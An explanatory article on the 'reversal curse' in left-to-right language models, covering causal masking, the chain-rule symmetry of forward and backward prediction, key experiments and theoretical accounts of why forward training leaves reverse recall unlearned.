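# How left-to-right training shapes what language models know and how well they predict themselves

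## What it means for a language model to have a direction

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Most models in use work in one direction. They predict each word from the words before it, and they write their replies in the same order. Researchers call them left-to-right, causal or autoregressive models, and examples include GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes them as the most common language models today.

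Left-to-right training may affect what a language model can do, even though people also read and write in one direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that a left-to-right model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that runs from B to A. Direction may also affect whether a model plans ahead and how well it can predict what it is about to write. The word "direction" covers several different properties of a model, so it helps to separate them before attributing any of these effects to direction.

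### Tokens, prediction and loss

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before training, an algorithm builds the list of tokens by starting from single characters (in practice, the bytes that encode them) and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair. The textbook's chapter *Words and Tokens* gives typical vocabulary sizes of 50,000 to 200,000. Most English words are single tokens, but a word that was missing from the algorithm's data, such as "lower", might be split into "low" and "er". Reversing a text for a language model therefore means reversing the order of its tokens while keeping the letters within each token in order. Words that are single tokens keep their normal spelling, but the pieces of a split word switch places, so "low" and "er" become "er" and "low".

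Given a stretch of text, a left-to-right model outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

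During training, the program compares the model's probabilities at each position with the token that actually comes next. It then computes the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the text in the example continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. The program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the program always supplies the correct preceding text, whatever the model would have predicted there. Each position in a passage is therefore a separate training example, and the computer can process all of them at once.

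Making all the predictions at once requires keeping the model from seeing the answers. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that build up a representation of the token at each position by drawing on the representations at other positions, a process called attention. The network computes a score for every pair of positions and converts the scores into shares, which determine how much one position draws on another. If position five could draw on position six, predicting the sixth token would be trivial, since the answer would already be there. A causal mask prevents this. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the program sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which the conversion turns into a share of exactly zero.

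The causal mask affects the model's internal representations as well as its final prediction. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" refers to the chicken. If "wide" replaces "tired", "it" refers to the road. Under a causal mask, the representation at "it" is the same in both sentences, because the word that determines the referent comes later. Later positions can attend to "it" but cannot change its representation.

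### The same text in two orders

The chain rule of probability lets a left-to-right model assign a probability to a whole text by multiplying its predictions together:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule holds equally well from the other end:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(xₙ) × P(xₙ₋₁ | xₙ) × … × P(x₁ | x₂, …, xₙ)

Suppose a language has only four texts, each two tokens long: ab with probability 0.4, ac with 0.2, db with 0.1 and dc with 0.3. In the forward direction, a text starts with a with probability 0.6 and then continues with b with probability 2/3, so P(ab) = P(a) × P(b | a) = 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. In the backward direction, a text ends in b with probability 0.5, and the token before it is a with probability 0.8, so P(ab) = P(b) × P(a | b) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The two directions also agree on the other three texts, so forward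 and backward predictions can represent exactly the same distribution of texts.

The total loss is also the same in both directions. For ab it is about 0.92, although the forward model has a loss of 0.51 on a and 0.41 on b, and the backward model 0.69 on b and 0.22 on a. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) states the general result and illustrates it with the 81 products of two single digits, written in the form 3 × 4 = 12. A forward model has a one in nine chance of guessing each factor, after which the product is certain. A backward model starts with the final 2, which ends 12 of the 81 lines. Four of those 12 lines have a 1 before the 2, and one of those four has 4 as its second factor, which makes the 3 certain. In both directions the probabilities multiply to one in 81, but the uncertainty falls in different places.

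These equalities apply to models that have learned the distribution perfectly. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained right-to-left models with up to 7 billion weights on 435 billion tokens, and they likewise write in *LEDOM* that the two orders share a theoretical optimum. A real network may get closer to that optimum in one order than in the other. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that all orders are valid but that some may pose harder prediction problems than others.

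### Why the reverse answer does not come free

If a forward model represents the whole distribution, it seems that it ought to be able to go from b back to a. The information is there, in a sense. Bayes' rule, which turns a probability of b given a into one of a given b, recovers it:

P(a | b) = P(a) P(b | a) / [P(a) P(b | a) + P(d) P(b | d)] = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8

The forward model can supply every number on the right-hand side, but a person or some part of the network still has to do the calculation. The denominator is a sum over everything that could have come before b. There are only two candidates here, but a three-token name and a vocabulary of 50,000 would give 125 trillion. Nearly all of them would have negligible probability, so a good shortlist would be enough. But ordinary text generation just runs the model on the text so far and takes the next token, without searching for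 candidates that could have come before b.

The other obstacle is, I think it fair to say, less obvious from the formula.

The forward model's problem in getting from b to a comes from the prompt. The user types b first, and the model computes what follows a text that opens with b. No text in the small language opens with b, so the question has no correct answer and training has not constrained the model's output. Two forward models could match all four probabilities exactly and still give completely different predictions for what follows an opening b. A right-to-left model can answer this query because it learned P(a | b) directly, but it has the same problem in getting from a to b.

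In real text, descriptions sometimes open sentences, and many facts appear in both orders, often within one document. Berglund and colleagues argue that a good learner would therefore learn this pattern and raise its probability for "B is A" after training on "A is B". The mathematics allows this but doesn't guarantee it. When the training text gives a fact in only one order, the loss contains no term for the other, and whether the network generalises has to be tested by experiment.

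### Three properties that share a name

A language model's "direction" can mean the order in which it predicts tokens during training, the positions it can attend to, or the order in which it writes. All three coincide in an ordinary left-to-right model, so they are easy to confuse.

The order of prediction determines which tokens a model is given when it predicts each token in training. A right-to-left model predicts each token from the tokens after it. Developers have to train such a model separately, and *BayesPrompt* (2026) stresses that it is not a converted forward model. A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. A masked diffusion model learns the same task with anything from a few tokens to the whole text hidden, so it can also write by starting with a fully masked text and filling it in over several steps.

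The choice of attention mask is separate from the choice of processing order. A causal mask blocks the tokens that come later in processing order, which may differ from reading order. Yin and colleagues, for example, built their right-to-left model by feeding reversed text to a standard causal transformer. *Why Any-Order Autoregressive Models Need Two-Stream Attention* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a network with an ordinary causal mask processes a text's tokens in a randomly shuffled order.

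Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* that left-to-right models normally have a causal mask and masked diffusion models normally have none, so comparing them directly mixes the effect of the training objective with the effect of the mask. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two models with almost identical networks, but the diffusion model still has a different training task, no causal mask and an extra input for the share of hidden text. Any of these could cause a difference in results. Xue and colleagues instead train both kinds of model with the same causal design. Masked diffusion training is mathematically equivalent to averaging over all possible orders of prediction, so in their set-up the training objectives differ only in the orders they cover.

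Training usually leads to a particular order of writing but doesn't require it. The diffusion model in the 2026 comparison writes in 100 steps, and at each step it keeps the predictions it is most confident in, wherever they fall in the text, so the last word may appear before the first. It could also fill in the blanks strictly from left to right, because its training included texts with everything after some point hidden.

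| Kind of model | Predicts a token from | May attend to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | the tokens before it | itself and earlier positions | first token to last |
| Right-to-left | the tokens after it | itself and later positions | last token to first |
| Masked | visible tokens on both sides | all positions | not normally used for writing |
| Masked diffusion | visible tokens on both sides, few or many | usually all positions | several tokens per step, in flexible order |
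| Any-order with a causal mask | the tokens before it in a shuffled order | itself and positions earlier in that order | in any order |

### Weights, context and unwritten answers

A model can have a fact available in two ways. Training can store the fact in the weights, where it persists across conversations, or the fact can appear in the context, the text the model is currently processing, which includes the user's prompt and whatever the model has written so far. Prompting changes the context and the network's momentary activity, but not the weights.

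The reverse query is hard only when the fact is in the weights and not in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues found that a model given "A is B" in its prompt can infer "B is A" without difficulty. The causal mask doesn't prevent this, because the question comes after the statement and the network can attend to both A and B. When the fact is only in the weights, the context contains B but not A.

Self-prediction, a model's prediction of its own behaviour, raises a related difficulty. Suppose a user asks a model what the last word of its answer would be, and tells it not to write the answer out. The model can't look the word up in the context because it hasn't written the answer yet. In the small language, the chance that a text will end in b is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.5, a sum over every way the text might begin. A right-to-left model gives that number as its first prediction. A left-to-right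 model can provide each probability in this sum, but has to combine them before it has written anything.

The prompts also differ, and the probabilities that a model assigns after "What would you answer to this question?" need not determine what it writes after the question itself. A network might overcome both difficulties by settling on a later word internally before reaching it, and by using that same internal state when asked about itself. If the user lets the model write its answer first, the difficulty mostly disappears, because the last word is then in the context and the model can copy it.

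## The failure to recall a fact in reverse

A fair test of reversal needs statements that hold in both directions. Many sentences of the form "A is B" do not, so a model that reversed all of them would make many mistakes. "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" can be reversed because only one person fits the description. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) gives the example of "dogs are a type of mammal", whose valid reverse is the weaker "mammals include dogs", not "mammals are a type of dog".

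A family relationship can be reversed by changing the word for it. If B is A's mother, then A is B's child. But B may have other children, so the reverse question can have several right answers where the forward question has one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, include such questions, for example who was born on a certain date, and argue that a model that can reverse facts should still get some of them right. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, instead add detail until only one answer remains. Several films may have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so their question also names the director.

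Berglund and colleagues suggest testing whether models can infer "not X implies not Y" from "X implies Y", but that inference is invalid. For example, rain implies wet streets, but a lack of rain doesn't imply dry streets, because streets can get wet in other ways.

### Three experiments from 2023

The first experiment of Berglund and colleagues used invented celebrities, so that the facts could not have been in any model's training data. GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random to produce sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first in one set of 30 facts, and the description always came first in another set of 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. A third set gave every fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that facts about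 people appear in either order. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on all three sets, meaning that they continued training the finished model on these texts, and tested it with new wordings.

When tested in the trained order, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, produced the right name for 96.7% of the description-first facts and the right description for 50.0% of the name-first facts. The second score is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word. In the reverse order, the model's accuracy was 0.1% on description-first facts and 0.0% on name-first facts.

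Counting only exact answers could miss partial learning, because a model could learn a little about the reverse direction without the right name becoming its top choice. For the name-first facts, the researchers therefore also compared the probability of the correct name, given the description, with that of a random name from the training data. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In eleven of them, the random name was slightly more probable. Changing the training settings, switching to a Llama model and enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents didn't help either. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same near-zero result for a model with a billion weights that learned facts only in the forward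 order.

The second experiment tested GPT-4 on real people, without fine-tuning. The researchers took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It could name the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it each parent's name and asked for a child, it succeeded 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son.

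The two percentages are less comparable than they look. The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already answered the forward query, which favours the forward direction. However, the researchers gave GPT-4 ten tries at each reverse query, because a parent may have several children, and required only one right answer.

A more serious difficulty is that outsiders don't know what text GPT-4 learned from. Berglund and colleagues suppose that fewer pages introduce the parent before the celebrity, which would explain the gap. But if the training text contained the reverse order for a third of the pairs, GPT-4 could have scored 33% without reversing anything. They also considered that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals. Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity, so privacy training is unlikely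 to be the whole explanation. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this experiment tentative.

The third experiment replaced facts with instructions. Each training text gave the answer to use for a question, such as "Charlotte's Web" for "What was your favorite book as a child?" In one dataset the instructions put the question first ("Answer X with Y"), and in the other they put the answer first ("Answer with Y when you see X"). Both versions describe the same behaviour. For 1,000 of the 1,100 question-answer pairs, the training data also showed the question followed by the prescribed answer, to demonstrate that the instructions should be carried out. The test used the other 100 pairs.

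Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights gave the prescribed answer more than 80% of the time after question-first instructions, but less than 7% of the time after answer-first ones. The researchers attributed the few successes to chance, because a model can pick an answer from the training data that happens to suit the question.

This result extends the problem from facts to behaviour. The models had to act on the instruction rather than report it, and a thousand demonstrations had shown them how. Whether a written rule changed a model's behaviour depended on which half of the rule came first. The instructions were very simple, though, and the experiment doesn't show how far the same holds for long documents that describe a model's intended conduct in many ways.

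### The exception: facts in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could reverse a fact given in its prompt. Without fine-tuning the model, they showed it three worked examples and then one of the invented facts, and asked for the reverse. Three of the four model sizes scored 100% in both directions. The smallest, with 350 million weights, scored 100% in one direction and 96.67% in the other.

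So even a small model can reverse a statement in its prompt. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) treats this as a different problem from reversing a fact stored in the weights. The distinction suggests a remedy that Allen-Zhu and Li recommend, which is to have the program look up a relevant document and add it to the prompt.

### Training from scratch and tracing influence

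Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. This avoided a possible objection to fine-tuning experiments, that they add a handful of odd facts to a finished model too late to affect how it organises knowledge. Each biography gave the person's name, then six attributes: date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and the employer's city. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models to answer reverse queries about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

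These models had far more help than GPT-3 did, since they had been trained on this exact task with data about up to 50,000 people. They still scored close to zero on the remaining people, even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Neither giving each person five differently worded biographies nor using larger models with 50 times as much data changed this. Accuracy improved only when the researchers rewrote the biographies to put some attributes before the name, which meant the question no longer required reverse recall.

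Allen-Zhu and Li showed that the order of the training text matters to left-to-right models. They attribute the failure to recall facts in reverse to left-to-right training, but their experiments on reverse queries used only models trained that way. Showing that the direction of training is the cause requires a comparison with models trained in some other way.

They also asked GPT-4 for neighbouring sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*. It produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. As with the celebrities, nobody outside the company could check the training data, but here the order is easy to guess because every copy of the novel prints the sentences in the same sequence. The effect doesn't depend on logic, since a sentence in a novel does not imply the one before it. A person who knew the book by heart might also struggle to recall the preceding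 sentence.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used influence functions to estimate how much adding a particular text to the training data would change a model's probability for some output. They tested models with up to 52 billion weights on the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the invented answer "Zorald Pfaff". Training sentences that put the office before the name had a strong influence, even when worded quite differently, but sentences that began with the name had less.

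The name-first sentence still had a weaker influence because it made the string "Zorald Pfaff" more likely in general. Its influence stayed the same when the researchers deleted the office from the sentence, so it contributed nothing about who he was.

The same pattern appeared in translation. For a prompt that asked for Mandarin, the most influential texts were mostly English passages followed by their Mandarin translations. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two halves cut the influence by a factor of ten or more, although in their printed example it fell only from 0.116 to 0.030.

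Influence functions estimate the effect of small changes around a model's final weights, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to generalise across word orders through larger changes that the method misses. The models trained from scratch help address this concern because they went through the whole of training and still did not generalise. They had far fewer than 52 billion weights, but the two methods have different weaknesses and their results support the same conclusion.

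### Missing knowledge or missing recall

A model that can't produce an answer may still recognise it. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and tested them with open and multiple-choice questions. The scores for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights are typical of the six. The open-question scores measure how many of the right answer's words appear in the reply. Guessing among the four multiple-choice options would give 25%.

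| Order in training | Question | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name given, find the description | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | Description given, find the name | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | Name given, find the description | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| Description first | Description given, find the name | 86.1 | 31.4 |

After training on text that put each person's name before their description, the model almost never produced the right name from a description, but it picked the right name from four options about three-quarters of the time. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model has learned the link between person and description, and that the reversal curse is more likely a weakness in backward recall.

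Recall is a fair name for the problem, but the multiple-choice result is weaker evidence of two-way knowledge than it seems. The options put the name in the prompt, so the model can recall the description from each name and match it to the question, even if it has learned no link from description to name.

The results for description-first facts support this reading. The model could not recall these descriptions from the names, and it did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions. Surprisingly, it also failed when the question supplied the description, although it could easily answer the same question without the options. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to start from names. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. Even after description-first training, with the description in the question, the fact began with a name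 70 to 89% of the time. In one case, the training text said that Uriah Hawthorne had composed an underwater symphony, but the model took the name Xavier Pendleton from the options, wrote that he had composed it, and chose him.

### Where the failure stands in recent models

Calderon and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, on 13 models including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, all of which now have successors. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote questions in both directions, with the forward direction following the order in which the two names or terms appear in the article. To separate missing knowledge from failed recall, they first checked whether a model could supply each fact when given the passage leading up to it. They then compared the two directions on the facts the model could supply.

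When answering directly, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts on forward queries and 74% on reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. The check on the passage might have favoured forward queries, since it asks for the same answer as they do, but the difference remained when the researchers dropped the check. In multiple choice, the reverse questions were no harder than the forward ones, and for nine models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models hold the association in both directions, but the same doubt applies as before, because the options supply the missing name.

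Many recent models can also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 gained 12 percentage points on forward queries and 19 on reverse ones, which shrank the gap from 9 points to 2. The gap did not narrow for the smaller Gemma 3 models, which had no special training in reasoning and were only prompted to think step by step.

Gaps of 9 and 2 points are much smaller than those found in 2023, but they don't show that newer models have learned to reverse facts. Facts on Wikipedia also appear on other pages, often in different wordings, so a model may have seen a fact in both orders and not need to reverse it. Berglund and colleagues had already warned that large and varied training data could hide the problem.

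Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model in the test by Calderon and colleagues that did not do worse on reverse questions. But when Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned it on invented celebrities from the 2023 dataset, it failed on the reverse queries when answering without reasoning, even with 16 tries at each. They had also trained it to produce names from the dataset at random, so the failure was not simply due to the names never having been outputs. The model's ability to answer reverse queries about well-known facts evidently did not carry over to new facts learned in one order.

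They then trained the model to reason about what it had learned, first with worked examples and then by rewarding correct answers. This training used some of the name-first celebrities, and the test used 30 others. Reasoning made the model much more accurate than the plain fine-tuned model, but still less accurate than a model with the facts in its prompt.

One of the successful chains of reasoning shows how it managed this. The model had to name a free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It wrote down a name, Cassidy Hammond, recalled that this was the architect of a floating city, and rejected it. It did the same with a hoverboard racer, a mystery writer, an astronaut and many more, returning to some of them twice. Each step used a fact in its trained order, from name to description. In effect, the model wrote out the search through a shortlist that Bayes' rule requires.

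Such a search works moderately well with 120 names. The model has to come up with the right name and then recall that person's description correctly, and Chaudhry and colleagues found that it often failed at the second step. They had more success with another set of invented facts, about categories and their properties, where the model could sometimes reach the reversed fact through a chain of other facts. Reasoning helped much less when the model could only get the answer by reversing a single fact.

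Models can work around this failure for some texts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could give the Bible verse before a quoted one by writing down the quoted verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. This worked because Bible texts on the internet print numbers both before and after the verses, so the model had learned to recall a verse's number from its text as well as its text from its number.

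Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helps a model answer simple factual questions that it could hardly ever answer directly. But when the model makes up a fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

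## Why forward training leaves the reverse answer unlearned

The experiments on invented celebrities showed that left-to-right models fail to reverse new facts, but they did not show what happens to the weights during training. We can see this in a much simpler model, which is a single table of weights with a row for every token it can read and a column for every token it can write next.

### Three couples in a table

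Suppose the vocabulary is six names from three married couples: Alice and Bob, Carol and Dan, and Erin and Frank. To complete "Alice's husband is", the program takes the six entries in Alice's row, raises e to the power of each, and divides each result by the sum of all six results to get six probabilities. All entries start at zero, so at first every name has a probability of one in six.

Let w(Alice, Bob) be the entry in Alice's row and Bob's column. The loss on "Alice's husband is Bob" is

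loss = −w(Alice, Bob) + ln(e^w(Alice, Alice) + … + e^w(Alice, Frank))

Every term comes from Alice's row, so a training step changes only that row. With a step size of 1, it adds 1 − p to the correct entry, where p is the current probability of the correct name, and subtracts the current probability of each other name from that name's entry. The first step adds 5/6 to w(Alice, Bob) and subtracts 1/6 from each of the other five entries. This raises the probability of Bob from 0.17 to 0.35. The second step raises it to 0.54, and the third to 0.67.

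After one step on each of the three couples, the table looks like this:

| Name read | Alice | Carol | Erin | Bob | Dan | Frank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | **0.83** | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Carol | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | **0.83** | −0.17 |
| Erin | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | **0.83** |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
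| Frank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer "Bob's wife is", the program looks up Bob's row, which is still all zeros, so it gives Alice a probability of one in six, the same as Carol or Frank. A thousand more training steps on "Alice's husband is Bob" would not change that. Berglund and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-3, where the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

Adding reverse examples for other couples doesn't help either. If the training text also contains "Bob's wife is Alice" and "Dan's wife is Carol", those sentences fill in Bob's and Dan's rows, but Frank's stays at zero. The rows share nothing, so the table can't generalize from the first two couples to the third.

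A right-to-left model trained on the three forward sentences would fill in the bottom half of the table and leave the top half at zero.

### Asymmetric weights

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* that training produces this asymmetry in two simplified models. One is a one-layer transformer that reads three-token sentences made up of a name, a relation and another name. It reduces to the table above under the assumptions that each name is a single token, all weights start at zero, the last token read does not attend to itself, and training adjusts the table's entries directly. During training, the probability of the forward answer approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse answer never rises above that of a random guess, which is one divided by the vocabulary size. This holds even when the training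 data gives other pairs in both orders.

Under these assumptions, the relation has no influence on the prediction, because it is the last token read and can't attend to itself. The model would give the same answer for Alice's husband and Alice's employer. It also can't learn that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", because it can't tell the two relations apart.

In the other model, each name is a random vector, a list of d numbers, and a single matrix Θ gives the score for writing y after x as xᵀΘy. Here the rows are not completely separate, because random vectors overlap slightly and a step on one pair can affect another. But long random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the effect is small. If L is the loss on the training data and L_rev the loss on one withheld reverse fact, then at every time t

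L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

where ε can be as small as one likes if the vectors are long enough. With ε = 0.01, cutting the training loss to a thousandth of its starting value would leave at least 93% of the reverse loss. The proof needs enormous vectors, with more than a trillion numbers each for only three couples. In practice, Zhu and colleagues found that the necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

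They also tested a transformer with 24 layers, to which neither proof applies. They trained it on 140 pairs in both orders and another 60 in one order only. Over ten runs, it learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the 60 missing reversals. They then gave the model single names and recorded its scores for the next token, in effect reconstructing the table. The scores were high for every direction that had appeared in training and close to zero for the missing ones.

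One could make the weights symmetric by changing the loss so that every step on A-to-B also raised B-to-A. But Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained this way on "John is tall" might also learn "tall is John".

The same reasoning covers facts that have to be chained. Suppose the training text includes "Alice's husband is Bob" and, separately, "Bob's employer is Acme". Training on these sentences raises the entries from Alice to Bob and from Bob to Acme, but not the entry from Alice to Acme, so the model can't directly output where Alice's husband works. If it outputs "Bob" first, it can then use the entry from Bob to Acme. Zhu and colleagues prove this for the one-layer model and take it as one reason why writing out intermediate steps helps.

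### When weights are shared

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model might need to see A follow B somewhere in its training text before it can answer from B to A. Ma and colleagues dispute this. They also study a one-layer transformer, but in theirs, as in real networks, training adjusts two matrices whose product is the table. Changing one number in either matrix can shift many entries of the table together.

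Many tables would give the right answers to the training questions. When the table is the product of two trained matrices, training tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm among those that separate right from wrong answers by a fixed margin. The nuclear norm measures a table's size and stays low when all the rows are built from a few shared patterns. Ma and colleagues prove that, after training on forward facts alone, this table still has only zeros in the block from B to A, so sharing weights is not enough for the model to learn the reverse answers.

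They fix this by adding sentences that map each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They call these sentences an identity bridge, an idea they took from research on chained facts. The sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but adding them provably makes the same one-layer model give the right reverse answers.

The reason is easiest to see with one couple and no relation words. The forward sentence requires a positive entry from Alice to Bob, say 1. The bridge also requires 1 from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob. No sentence constrains the entry from Bob to Alice, so the preference for a small norm determines it.

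| Training sentences | Bob-to-Alice entry | Alice's row (Alice, Bob) | Bob's row (Alice, Bob) | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Forward only | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 2 |
| Forward and bridge | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 2.24 |
| Forward and bridge | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |

The smallest solution leaves the reverse entry at zero unless the bridge is present. In that case it fills the entry in, because the two rows then become identical and one pattern can produce both.

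But if the rows are identical, the model has to use the relation word to determine that Bob's wife is Alice and not Bob. Ma and colleagues represent "wife" by the exact negative of the vector for "husband", so when the model learns that "husband" favours the men's names, it automatically learns that "wife" favours the women's. They justify this by how word vectors tend to line up in trained models, but it means the one-layer model starts with the two relations already paired as opposites.

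The bridge would not work in the plain table, where a training step on "The name of Bob is Bob" raises the entry from Bob to Bob and slightly lowers the one from Bob to Alice. The two proofs are consistent because they concern different ways of storing the weights. I think the shared version is more realistic because a real transformer also multiplies matrices, but both versions leave out nearly everything else in a language model.

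### The identity bridge in a real model

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights on 100 invented couples, and separately on 100 pairs of parent and child. The simple bridge failed because the model learned to copy the name in the question. After training on "The name of Alice is Alice", it never learned to name Bob's wife, and about 60% of the time it answered that the wife of Bob was Bob.

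A reworded version did much better. Its training set had these questions and answers:

- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob. (six copies)
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

The model correctly answered about 50% of test questions such as "The wife of Bob is?", while a model trained only on the forward facts stayed near zero. The wording works because "Alice's husband" and "Bob" now have the same answer, the name Bob. The model also learns that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice, and it can apply this to "Bob". Similarly, a model that learns that two people live in Japan and that one speaks Japanese may infer that the other does too.

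Copying interferes even with this version. The model learned the copying shortcut within a few steps, mostly lost it over the first 200, and then slowly drifted back towards it. Accuracy also depended on name length, from close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers to only 10% for three-token names.

Ma and colleagues describe their method as the first to work without reversed training data or a change to the model. No training sentence says that Bob's wife is Alice, but one gives Alice as the wife of a man described as Alice's husband, which trains the model to produce the right name after the right relation. That sentence is closer to reversed data than the simpler "The name of Alice is Alice," which didn't work. The experiment shows that the model can transfer an answer from a description of Bob to his name, but not that a model can reverse a fact after seeing only the forward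 sentence.

### Left-to-right models that do reverse

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that left-to-right training doesn't rule out reversal. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, they trained ordinary left-to-right transformers from scratch on the relationships within 1,000 invented families. The training text included every relationship for half the families but left out who was whose father or mother for the rest. The models had to work these out from facts such as who was whose son.

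The researchers trained 27 models on the same data, varying the random starting point and the weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. Every model learned all the training facts. Every model with weight decay below 1.0 failed on the facts missing from the training data. At 1.0 or above, some models got nearly all of those facts right and others still failed.

All 27 models trained in the same direction on the same sentences, so direction can't explain why only some succeeded. It may still explain why the reverse facts needed special conditions. The test was also easier than it sounds. Members of a family shared a surname, which left about three candidates for each answer, so a model could get about a third of the answers right by guessing within the family.

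Kim and colleagues examined one successful and one unsuccessful model. In the middle layers of the successful one, they could describe each relation by a matrix M that gave a high score sᵀMo when person o had that relation to person s. Swapping the rows and columns of the matrix for "husband" produced a matrix that worked for "wife", so a network with this structure doesn't have to store the two directions separately. They found no such structure in the unsuccessful model. The second model of Zhu and colleagues had a similar formula, but nothing in it linked a relation to its inverse.

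Reverse accuracy also depended on weight decay in Ma and colleagues' experiment. It was 12% with a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. They expected an effect like this because weight decay favours tables with a small nuclear norm. Both studies suggest that a model is more likely to reverse facts when its training favours compact solutions.

### One person, two representations

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture that a transformer doesn't learn to treat its two representations of a person or thing as the same, a problem they call inconsistency. When the model reads a name, its lower layers combine the tokens into a representation of the person. When it is about to write a name, its upper layers hold a representation of the person it will name. If the model doesn't treat these as the same person, training on "Alice's husband is Bob"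 affects Bob as an answer but not Bob as a subject. A question about Bob's wife starts from Bob as a subject, so the training doesn't help the model answer it.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) offers a similar hypothesis for chained facts, that a representation suited to producing a name may be unsuited to looking up further facts about what it names. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, tested the identity bridge on this problem with a small GPT-2 model. After training on A-to-B and B-to-C, the model never got from A to C. When they added examples that mapped B to itself, it succeeded 99.7% of the time. The similarity between its internal representations of A and B rose from 0.02 to 0.96, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. This resembles the small example above, where the bridge makes the two rows identical.

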